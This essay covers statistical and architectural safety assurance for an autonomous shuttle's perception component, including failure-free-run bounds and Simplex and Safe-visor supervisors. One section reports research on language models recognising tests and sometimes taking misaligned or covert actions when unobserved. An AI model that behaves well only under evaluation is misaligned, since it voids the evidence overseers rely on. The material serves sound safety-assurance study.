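*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners think the fidelity a simulation needs depends on the purpose of the test. A simulation that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. If engineers want to know whether a self-driving shuttle's planner can cope with a cyclist who keeps disappearing from the list of detected objects, they need an accurate planner and realistic message timing, but the simulated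 street can be a flat grey surface. If they want to know whether the perception component recognises cyclists at dusk, they need accurate light and camera noise, but the accuracy of the simulated brakes hardly matters.

Sorokin and colleagues provide some evidence that using a detailed simulator selectively makes testing more efficient. They trained a model to predict where a simpler simulator would agree with the detailed one, and used the detailed one only for the remaining scenarios. In the same amount of testing time, this found on average 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. They counted only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. However, when they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for one driving system and 16% for another. That rate of missed failures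 is acceptable when the goal is to find faults quickly, but not when it is to show that few remain.

It is harder to know in advance which features of the real system matter. The kidney researchers didn't realize that the image format mattered until the silent trial failed. Borg and colleagues found that one of their set-ups was losing a fifth of its messages because the receiving software was too slow, and they had to run each scenario twenty times to make sure that this didn't distort the results. If engineers leave out details that seem irrelevant, the emulated copy may not reproduce failures that those details cause in the real system.

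A short shadow run can reveal such omissions before the operator spends much on the copy. The engineers could record a week of real images and processing times, reproduce some of the same scenes in the emulated copy, and compare the component's behaviour. If its lists match in daylight but not in rain, the operator should spend next on simulating rain. For timing, a spare onboard computer would probably be cheaper and more accurate than an imitation. Images will probably remain the most expensive part, because practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* still find shadows, reflections and the behaviour of materials difficult to reproduce. For those conditions, filming the real campus and adding virtual pedestrians may be cheaper than building a convincing artificial campus.

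## What a failure-free run in the sandbox shows

Even if the copy is accurate enough and the perception component drives the copied shuttle for weeks without a failure, the operator still has to decide how strong that evidence is. To test the component against a tolerable violation probability, such as 1 in 10,000 per run, someone must first work out how many failure-free runs would show that the component meets it.

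### From a limit to a number of runs

A run is a five-minute drive in the emulated copy, and it fails if the copied shuttle comes within two metres of a person while moving. Let *p* be the probability that a run fails, and assume for now that *p* is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The engineers don't know *p*, but they can reject any value that would have made their clean record unlikely. At 95% confidence, they reject every value that gives the record less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the highest value they cannot reject is

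*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is very nearly 3/*n*. For a hundred clean runs, the exact bound is 0.0295 and the approximation gives 0.03. Ten clean runs show very little, since a component that fails a quarter of its drives has a 6% chance of passing all ten.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 runs, or about 30,000. That is 2,500 hours of driving, which fifty copies running in parallel could finish in just over two days.

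Every run has to finish without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 runs to establish the same limit, and the engineers have to choose between the plans before they start. If they plan 30,000 runs, see a failure and keep adding runs until the results meet the limit, they give a bad component extra chances to pass.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" means a component with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that a component meets the limit also depends on how good such components usually are, so a clean record doesn't make it 95% likely. If a supplier submits ten versions in turn, all slightly worse than the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

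The bound also covers only the failures that somebody notices. If the scoring software catches half of them, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a limit of only 2 in 10,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows a further problem with records that don't separate different kinds of failure. For a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, such records can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The shuttle's log should therefore distinguish missing a cyclist from detecting one who isn't there.

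### Failures too rare to test for

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation as well as runs. To support a failure rate of at most one per billion hours, a component would have to run for about three billion hours without failing, which would take a single copy about 342,000 years.

Airliners have a requirement of this size for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over thirty years. But they conclude that nobody can show that complex software meets it by watching the software run. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, their formula gives a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) that the next *t* hours will also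 be failure-free. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion and examine two ways around it. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

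The other way is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Two perception networks trained on similar street images could easily miss the same cyclist.

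*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula above to the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show safety with respect to deaths and injuries, but they note that a few million miles without failure could be enough for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

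Experience since then fits this distinction. Waymo's taxis have covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, a page from the lobby group NetChoice. That is still short of 275 million, but plenty for comparing crash rates. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, makes such a comparison and favours Waymo, but notes that companies must report crashes and not the miles they drive. Waymo gathered this evidence largely by carrying passengers, so it could not have been a condition for starting the service.

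In a sandbox, ten thousand servers, each simulating ten hours of driving per hour, would get through three billion hours in less than three and a half years. Butler and Finelli agree that fast testing can help for systems that rarely receive an input, but a camera network receives many every second. The test also needs a way to check each answer.

Even with enough servers, the claim would still depend on the simulator's accuracy. Strigini (2025) showed in a workshop talk how to calculate the effect of this kind of doubt. If an argument for a failure probability of 10^−7 is 90% likely to be sound, and the failure probability is 10^−2 when the argument is wrong, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2, or about 10^−3. Running the simulator ten times longer would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

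### Using what engineers already know

The figure of 30,000 runs is based on the assumption that the engineers know nothing about the component beforehand. A Bayesian calculation starts with what they believe before the test and updates it with the results. The starting belief is hard to justify, particularly when the test produces no failures and so adds little information.

Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version that asks for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this statement, which after a clean test means that the component either only just meets the goal or only just misses the required limit *p*. After *n* clean runs, the probability that it meets the limit is at least

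θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

In the car example, the goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million miles without a death are enough if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car meets this goal. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles, well above the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

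For the shuttle, suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 runs and the goal is 1 in a million. If the engineers are already 90% confident that the component meets the goal, the test shrinks from 30,000 runs to about 7,500, but if they are only 10% confident, it grows to about 52,000. The break-even point is close to 50%, so in this example prior evidence shortens the test only if the engineers already think the component is more likely than not to be a hundred times more reliable than the limit requires.

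Starting with 90% confidence in a bought-in perception network is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could rest on a simple, verifiable safety system that backs up the learned parts. That could justify a strong starting belief about the whole shuttle, but not about the network running alone in a sealed environment, so 30,000 is the better figure for the network.

### How a watchdog changes the sum

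An operator may be able to show that a component is safe enough to run for five minutes without being able to show that it is safe for ten years. There is a precedent in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* argues that certifying a new aircraft type requires confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet's operation, and that failure-free operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles and calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that keeps the risk below a chosen level.

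A watchdog can enforce such a horizon. After 300 failure-free hours in the sandbox, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 0.01 failures an hour. At that rate, the risk of a failure in a five-minute live trial is below about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,200. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about 0.0003, which is lower because it is a single estimate, not an upper bound, and assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate. Lu and colleagues gave no reason for their five-minute limit, but a team could use this calculation to derive such a limit.

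The 300 hours should consist of 3,600 separate five-minute runs. If the component tends to fail just after starting, perhaps while the camera adjusts to the light, one continuous 300-hour run tests that moment only once, even though every live trial includes it. With 3,600 runs, the bound per run is 3/3,600, the same 0.0008, and it holds even if the failure rate varies within a run.

A watchdog limits each trial, but the risk still adds up across trials. Twelve five-minute trials a day amount to an hour of live driving, with a risk of up to 1% a day. If the operator wants to run a hundred of these trials with a total risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, the component first needs about 25,000 failure-free hours in the sandbox.

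Failure-free live trials add evidence, but slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 300 hours without a failure justify another 18 minutes of operation at a risk of 1 in 1,000. If those 18 minutes also pass without a failure, the next period allowed is only about a second longer. An operator who kept going this way until the total reached 600 hours would have had an even chance of a failure along the way, although the risk at each step was only 1 in 1,000. A fleet has to share the allowed time, so twenty shuttles could run for only 54 seconds each.

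### When live conditions differ from the test

All of this holds only if the five-minute live trial resembles the sandbox runs. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van about once in 2,000 hours of ordinary service, and the component misses the child every time. The chance that 300 hours of ordinary driving include no such event is 86%. The bound of 0.01 failures an hour is correct for ordinary service, where the true rate is 0.0005. But if the live trial takes place outside a school at closing time, where a child steps out once in ten hours, the failure rate is 0.1 an hour, ten times the bound.

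In a sandbox, engineers can stage a child stepping out as often as they like, which they couldn't safely do on a street. If the component passes 300 varied scenes of this kind, its chance of missing the child is below 1%. At one such event per 2,000 hours, that means at most one failure per 200,000 hours from this cause. The calculation depends on realistic scenes and a good estimate of how often the event happens, and it doesn't cover events nobody thought of.

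The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. A fixed network gives the same output for the same recording, so replaying one drive 30,000 times amounts to a single test. Varying the recording slightly adds only a little evidence. If the 30,000 runs are 300 scenes in a hundred nearly identical versions each, the true bound may be closer to 1% than to 0.01%. Salako and Muhammad treat independence as an approximation at best, since one decision by a driving system affects the next.

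When conditions change, earlier failure-free runs keep at most part of their value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven without failure through autumn and winter and is about to drive in spring and summer. Difficult scenes make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that the new season is no worse. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenes from the colder months count for about as much as 120 from the warmer ones. This credit depends on moving to easier conditions, so a shuttle that passed its tests in July should get none for January.

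Retraining the network is a bigger change because any part of its behaviour may differ afterwards. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini add that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault and could make the software worse by any amount. The count of clean runs therefore restarts from zero after retraining.

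Starting again is faster in a sandbox than on the road, since the engineers can rerun all 30,000 drives in two days. But they should leave out any scenes they used to retrain the network or to choose between versions. A network retrained on the dusk recordings may pass them and still miss other cyclists at dusk.

The operator can add these doubts to the watchdog calculation, as Strigini suggests. If the operator is 90% sure that conditions match, and the risk of a five-minute trial is 5% when they don't, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.05, or nearly 0.006. That is about seven times the original figure. The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how even costly safety assessments can be wrong.

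### Whether the component behaves the same inside and outside

So far we have assumed that the component's behavior does not depend on whether it is in a test. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well such models tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. On AUC, the ranking measure from the kidney example, guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

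Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, using the questions that worked best for each model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three company families tested, the newest model scored highest, so models released since may do better still. These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The "real" transcripts also came from public collections that may not resemble any one company's traffic.

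Smaller models are much worse at recognizing when they are being tested. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with downloadable weights in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. Some of this apparent skill came only from recognizing a format, such as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used prompts that separated format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622.

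Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly reports that covert actions in tests became more common when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

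Nayan and colleagues measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, so good behaviour under observation doesn't fully explain the shifts. Some models changed a great deal and most changed little, so the operator has to measure the model it plans to use.

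If behaviour does depend on recognising the test, the 3/*n* bound can be far too low. For example, the shuttle's operator might add a language-model agent that answers passengers and can change the stops, and this agent might break its rules only when it believes nobody is testing it. If it recognises 90% of sandbox runs as tests, 30,000 clean runs contain only 3,000 informative ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs provides evidence about the rule-breaking.

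One check is to compare how often the model mentions being tested when it runs in the sandbox and when it is in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for the language model Beam. Except in tests that tried to trick it into breaking its rules, Beam mentioned testing about as often in the safety tests as in ordinary traffic. This is reassuring but incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones. A shadow run makes the inputs real, though an agent might still notice that its changes to stops never take effect.

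A fixed perception network raises this worry far less, because its parameters don't change between runs and it hasn't been trained on what a test is or what depends on passing one. It can still respond to artificial textures or unusual image compression, but those are flaws in the emulation that better images would fix.

Engineers can also check the network directly by feeding it identical images in the sandbox and on the shuttle's own computer, then comparing the lists it produces. If the lists match, any remaining difference in its behaviour on the road must come from the images or their timing. The main exception is a hidden trigger planted by the supplier, which the test images may never contain. The software around the network is also worth inspecting, because an ordinary program can read the date or the computer's name and act on it.

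### A release rule

A team can put all this into a rule that fits on a page. The following example, with illustrative numbers, would let the shuttle's perception component move from the sandbox to a few live trials.

| Part of the rule | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Requirement | In a five-minute drive, the moving shuttle never comes within two metres of a person. |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 drives, at 95% confidence. |
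| Number of runs | 30,000 drives with no failures, each based on a different scene. In addition, 300 clean scenes for each listed rare event, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. |
| Conditions covered | The campus route in daylight and at dusk, dry or in light rain, at up to five metres per second, in the proportions expected during the trials. Fog, snow and darkness are excluded. |
| What a pass allows | Twenty live trials of five minutes each, in the covered conditions, with a watchdog and an independent check on the output. |
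| Return to the sandbox | Any failure in a live trial; a retrained network; a new camera, image format, onboard computer or planner; a new route or season; or a rare event that is not on the list. |

If the conditions match, the chance of breaking the requirement at least once in the twenty trials is at most about 1 in 500. A breach might not cause an injury, because the independent check may stop the shuttle first, but the team shouldn't rely on that when it sets the limit. The log for every drive should record the software version, the conditions and the type of any failure, so that people can tell later which runs still count. For a language-model component, the rule would also need to limit how much its behaviour can differ between the sandbox and a shadow run.

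The team should sign the rule before the first run, because once the results are in, it is tempting to dismiss a single failure by deciding that the light was too poor to count as dusk.

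## Using the component's output while limiting the harm it can do

Once the perception component enters live trials, the planner acts on its lists of detected objects. Isolating the component doesn't prevent harm from a list that leaves out a cyclist, so engineers also need to limit what the rest of the system may do with the output.

### Harm from a component rated as not safety-relevant

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily a driver can control it. Low-risk combinations of these ratings get no safety integrity level and require only ordinary quality management (QM). An engineer could put a QM component in its own partition, show freedom from interference, and consider the safety work finished.

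*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this would be a mistake. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and its perception software detects whether it is on one. When the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the software wrongly identifies the road as the motorway. The driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. Nothing has broken down, and the software has sent a well-formed answer to the right recipient.

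ISO 26262 rates this hazard QM, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. One higher level of exposure would raise the rating to integrity level A. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as built but not well enough. In this example, it requires engineers to assess the remaining risk whatever the exposure.

The example is a hazard analysis, not a record of accidents, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high without calculating it. Their proposed remedies include checking the car's position with GPS, camera and radar together. They would allow one false classification in ten hours and mention a target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that allows one false classification every 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, something outside the perception software would have to keep 999 of every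 1,000 false classifications from causing an undesired event.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described as using simplicity to control complexity. It has an unverified controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler verified controller as a fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. On the shuttle, the perception component and the planner together are the unverified controller, because the planner's requests are only as good as the lists it receives. The fallback controller only brakes.

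The decision module needs a definition of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose the fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A shuttle moving at *v* metres per second then needs *v*²/6 metres to stop, which is 4.2 metres at 5 metres per second. Its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than its stopping distance.

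Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The planner requests a speed.
2. The decision module reads the shuttle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a sensor other than the camera.
3. It predicts the state at the next check if the shuttle carries out the request.
4. If that state is recoverable, the request goes to the brake controller.
5. If not, the fallback brakes, and it keeps control until the shuttle is well inside the recoverable region.

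The prediction in step 3 is essential. If the planner requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the shuttle covers half a metre before the next check and reaches 5.1 metres per second, from which it needs 4.3 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over when a stationary obstacle is 4.8 metres away. A module that checked only the present state would accept the request at 4.2 metres, and the shuttle would hit the obstacle at about 2 metres per second, even if the fallback braked from the next check onwards.

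This arrangement would catch the fault that the shadow run missed, in which the new component stops detecting any cyclist closer than four metres and the planner speeds up. The decision module's own sensor still detects the cyclist, so the fallback brakes when the shuttle is less than two metres away and stops it just in time. Engineers would add a margin, since cyclists move and sensors have errors.

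Simplex is appealing because engineers have to verify only the decision module and the fallback. They can replace the perception component every month without repeating that work, provided the shuttle itself doesn't change. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) reports that engineers have used Simplex for remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and advanced avionics.

Early versions ran all three parts as ordinary programs on one computer, so a fault in the operating system could disable the fallback along with the controller it was meant to replace. A later version moved the decision module and the fallback to a separate chip. Mohan and colleagues kept this separation and had the chip time the unverified controller's program. On an inverted pendulum, a standard test machine that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, they detected intrusions that changed the program's running time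 by as little as 0.6 microseconds. The method requires the control program to take almost exactly the same time on every cycle. It would suit the shuttle's brake controller much better than its perception component, which takes longer when the street is crowded.

### Calculating a larger recoverable region

The first Simplex designs used a Lyapunov function to find the recoverable region. The function gives each state a number, which keeps falling while the fallback is in control. The states whose number is below a chosen value form an ellipse, and a system that starts inside the ellipse stays inside under the fallback's control. The ellipse usually leaves out many states that the fallback could handle, so the decision module takes control away from the unverified controller more often than it needs to.

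In 2011 Stanley Bak, Karthik Manamcheri, Sayan Mitra and Marco Caccamo applied the word "sandbox" to this arrangement in *Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Zhong and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that Bak's team derived the decision module from backward reachability, which works backwards from the harmful states to find every state from which the fallback could not avoid them. All other states are recoverable. For the shuttle, the harmful states are those in which it touches an obstacle while moving, and the calculation gives the curve *d* = *v*²/6, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. An ellipse would have to fit on the safe side of that curve.

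Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that once engineers enlarge the region, the fallback may no longer be able to finish the task and may only be able to keep the system safe. It might leave the shuttle's passengers on the bridge until someone comes to help. In the original Simplex design, both controllers could finish the task, though the verified fallback did it less well. A fallback of that kind might drive the shuttle slowly to the next stop.

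These methods also assume that the present state and the command determine the next state, though some versions allow for disturbances of limited size. Gusts of wind, sensor noise and the behavior of other drivers don't have such clear limits, so Zhong's group used probabilities.

### How Safe-visor works

The name Safe-visor combines "safety advisor", the fallback, and "supervisor", the part that decides whose command the machine carries out. The group developed it in papers from 2019 to 2022. The 2021 version works with any system that follows

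*x*(*k* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*k*), *u*(*k*), *ς*(*k*)), *y*(*k*) = *h*(*x*(*k*)).

Here *x*(*k*) is the state at step *k*, *u*(*k*) is the command, *ς*(*k*) is random noise, and *y*(*k*) is the quantity the safety requirement is about.

#### Two cars and a requirement

Zhong and colleagues use the example of one car following another. The state consists of the gap *g* between the cars, the follower's speed *v* and the leader's speed *w*. At each step, a command *u* between −8 and 8 speeds the follower up or slows it down, and *z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution:

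- next gap = *g* − 0.15*v* + 0.15*w* − 0.03*u* + 0.006*z*
- next follower speed = 0.6*v* + *u*
- next leader speed = 0.6*w* + 0.1*z*

The gap between the cars must enter the range from 0 to 3 within the first eight steps and stay there for three more, and it must never leave the range from 0 to 10. The engineers write this requirement as a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol per step and moves between a fixed set of states. One symbol stands for a gap from 0 to 3, another for a gap between 3 and 10, and a third for anything outside 0 to 10. The automaton reaches its accepting state when the cars have met the requirement. Because its state records what has happened so far, the automaton can express rules that a fixed safe region can't, such as "once the gap is small, keep it small".

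The cars start with a gap of 2.5 and speeds of 2.4 and 1.5. Suppose the unverified controller sends the maximum command, 8, twice in a row. Without noise, the gap shrinks to 2.13 and then to 0.60, while the follower's speed rises to 9.44 and then to 13.66. A collision at the next step is then unavoidable, because even the command −8 would give a gap of −1.12. The follower could still have avoided it by braking after the first command.

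#### The safety advisor

To calculate the best fallback command, Zhong and colleagues replace the cars with a simpler model that has a finite number of states. They reduce the three quantities to one and divide its range into 100 cells. One extra state covers everything outside the range, and the table of probabilities for moving between the 101 states takes up 1.55 megabytes. Dividing up all three quantities would have produced a million states and a table of about 149,000 gigabytes.

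A computer then works backwards from the end of the run. In the simplest version, from 2019, let *V*ₙ(*x*) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps from state *x*. Unsafe states have the value 1, and safe states have the value 0 when no steps remain. For a safe state *x*,

*V*ₙ₊₁(*x*) = min over *u* of Σ *V*ₙ(*x*′) × P(*x*′ given *x* and *u*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *x*′. The command that achieves the minimum goes into a table. During operation, the advisor only has to look it up.

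The simple model and the cars don't behave identically, so the 2021 paper accounts for the difference in its guarantee. As long as the two models stay matched, their gaps differ by at most 0.80, which is large for a gap that is supposed to stay between 0 and 3. At each step they stay matched with a probability of at least 99%, and the remaining 1% adds up over many steps. If the cars took eight steps to meet the requirement, the method could guarantee success with a probability of at most 0.99⁸, or about 92%, even if nothing else could go wrong. The example tolerates a violation probability of 10%, so the mismatch alone could use up most of it.

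#### The supervisor's two tests

At each step, the supervisor first checks whether the simple model could still track the cars if they carried out the unverified command. If it couldn't, the supervisor rejects the command, because the advisor's table would no longer apply. In the example, the mismatch between the models must stay below 0.80 on a weighted scale. For a first command of 8, the published equations give a mismatch of at least 1.67, so the supervisor rejects it. For a command of 0, the mismatch is about 0.19. Rejecting the 8 is cautious, since the follower could have recovered from a single command of that size.

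The second test compares the estimated probability of a violation with the tolerable violation probability η. In the 2019 version, the supervisor accepts a command if

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₖ)(1 − *V*) ≥ 1 − η.

Each *r* is the risk the system took at an earlier step, given its state and command at the time. *V* is the probability of a later violation if the system carries out the unverified command now and follows the advisor from then on. The 2021 version also accounts for the mismatch between the models.

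Suppose η is 1%, so the product must be at least 0.99, and the first three steps carried risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Multiplying together one minus each risk gives 0.9960. If *V* is 0.5% for the next command, the product falls to 0.9910 and the supervisor accepts the command. If *V* is 0.7%, the product falls to 0.9890 and the advisor's command goes to the machine instead. The supervisor would have accepted either command at the first step, when there were no earlier risks.

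The supervisor counts past risks even if they caused no harm, because the guarantee applies to the whole run. If it counted only future risks, a controller could take a 1% risk ten times, for a total risk of nearly 10%. The supervisor also can't determine what the unverified controller would have done if noise had put the system on a different path, so it evaluates the controller on the path the system actually took.

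Zhong and colleagues prove that if the supervisor applies both tests at every step, the probability of violating the requirement during the run is at most η. The proof assumes that the advisor, acting alone, could keep that probability below η, but it assumes nothing about how the unverified controller works or was trained.

### How often Safe-visor accepted the unverified controller

A supervisor could meet almost any safety requirement by rejecting every command, so the share it accepts matters as much as the safety result.

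| Test | Tolerable violation probability | Runs that met the requirement without Safe-visor | Runs that met it with Safe-visor | Unverified commands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heating, simulated (2019) | 1% | 0% | 99.02% | 19.12% |
| Traffic light, simulated (2019) | 0.05% | 0% | 99.958% | 8.51% |
| Two cars, simulated (2021) | 10% | 55.87% | At least 90% | 27.27% |
| Electric motor, simulated (2021) | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 84.73% |
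| Drone, simulated (2022) | 1% | 0% | 100% | About 70% in each direction |
| Drone, real (2022) | 1% in the simulation | Not measured | Not measured | 2.50% east–west, 8.00% north–south |

The improvement from 0% to nearly 100% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the unverified controllers were deliberately bad. For example, the heating controller never switched the heater on, although it was −1 °C outside, and the two-car controller picked its commands at random. These are fair tests of whether the supervisor prevents harm, but they provide little evidence of how much useful work it would let a good controller do.

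The heating test shows that the supervisor uses the risk it is allowed. When the advisor controlled the heater alone, 0.82% of runs violated the requirement. With the unverified controller included, 0.98% did, just under the 1% limit.

The electric motor is a better test of usefulness because its controller was a neural network trained to reach a target speed. The researchers set that target close to the edge of the permitted range for about 12% of the seven-minute run. The supervisor rejected about 15% of the commands, which suggests that it mostly accepted them when the target was well inside the range.

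Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran the first test on a real machine in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*. A small drone had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle in each of the north–south and east–west directions. This version treats the vehicle as an opponent, so the guarantee covers any manoeuvre the vehicle makes up to a stated acceleration. That would be useful for the shuttle, because nobody can give reliable probabilities for what a pedestrian will do.

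With its neural-network controller alone, the real drone strayed more than half a metre from the vehicle. With Safe-visor it stayed within the limits, but the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's commands in one direction and 8% in the other, so the advisor was flying the drone nearly all the time. Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse on the real drone than in simulation because the model used to train it didn't match the real drone.

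The 70% acceptance rate in simulation is not directly comparable to the real result, because the simulated controller chose commands at random. Random commands partly cancel out, while a badly trained network may keep issuing commands in the same direction. An operator should still take the real result seriously. If the shuttle's supervisor rejected 95% of the planner's requests, passengers would be safe, but the new perception component would contribute almost nothing.

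The supervisor was fast enough for the real drone. It took about four milliseconds per decision, and the drone needed a command every 100 milliseconds. However, the supervisor ran on a powerful desktop computer on the ground and got the drone's position and velocity from a motion-capture system, which a shuttle on a public street does not have.

### Simplex on a partitioned computer

Simplex limits the harm from wrong outputs, and a hypervisor limits interference, so it makes sense to use both on one machine. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems. In each, a "rich" partition runs the neural network on Linux, and a "safe" partition contains the decision module, the fallback and the connection to the motors. The network can therefore reach the motors only through the decision module.

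#### The pendulum

The first system balanced an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. Its fallback was a standard controller with an elliptical recoverable region. The decision module calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipse. It switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the neural network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

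The decision module also checked whether the network's answers arrived on time. This check was sensible because the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. A slightly larger network would have missed deadlines, and the fallback would have had to handle late answers as well as wrong ones.

Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction because the computer had little time for it. They argue that the ellipse is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw the pendulum leave the true region between checks. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no state inside the ellipse from which the fallback failed. Their choice is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but as they acknowledge, sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. For the shuttle, the prediction takes only a few multiplications and prevents a collision,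 so there is no good reason to leave it out.

#### The rover

The second system was a small rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, gave the rover's neural network the distances straight ahead and to each side. The decision module used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

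The researchers tested the zones in three ways. They drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second to check that it had enough room to stop. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an attacker who had broken into the rich partition and doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the zones limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course without a collision.

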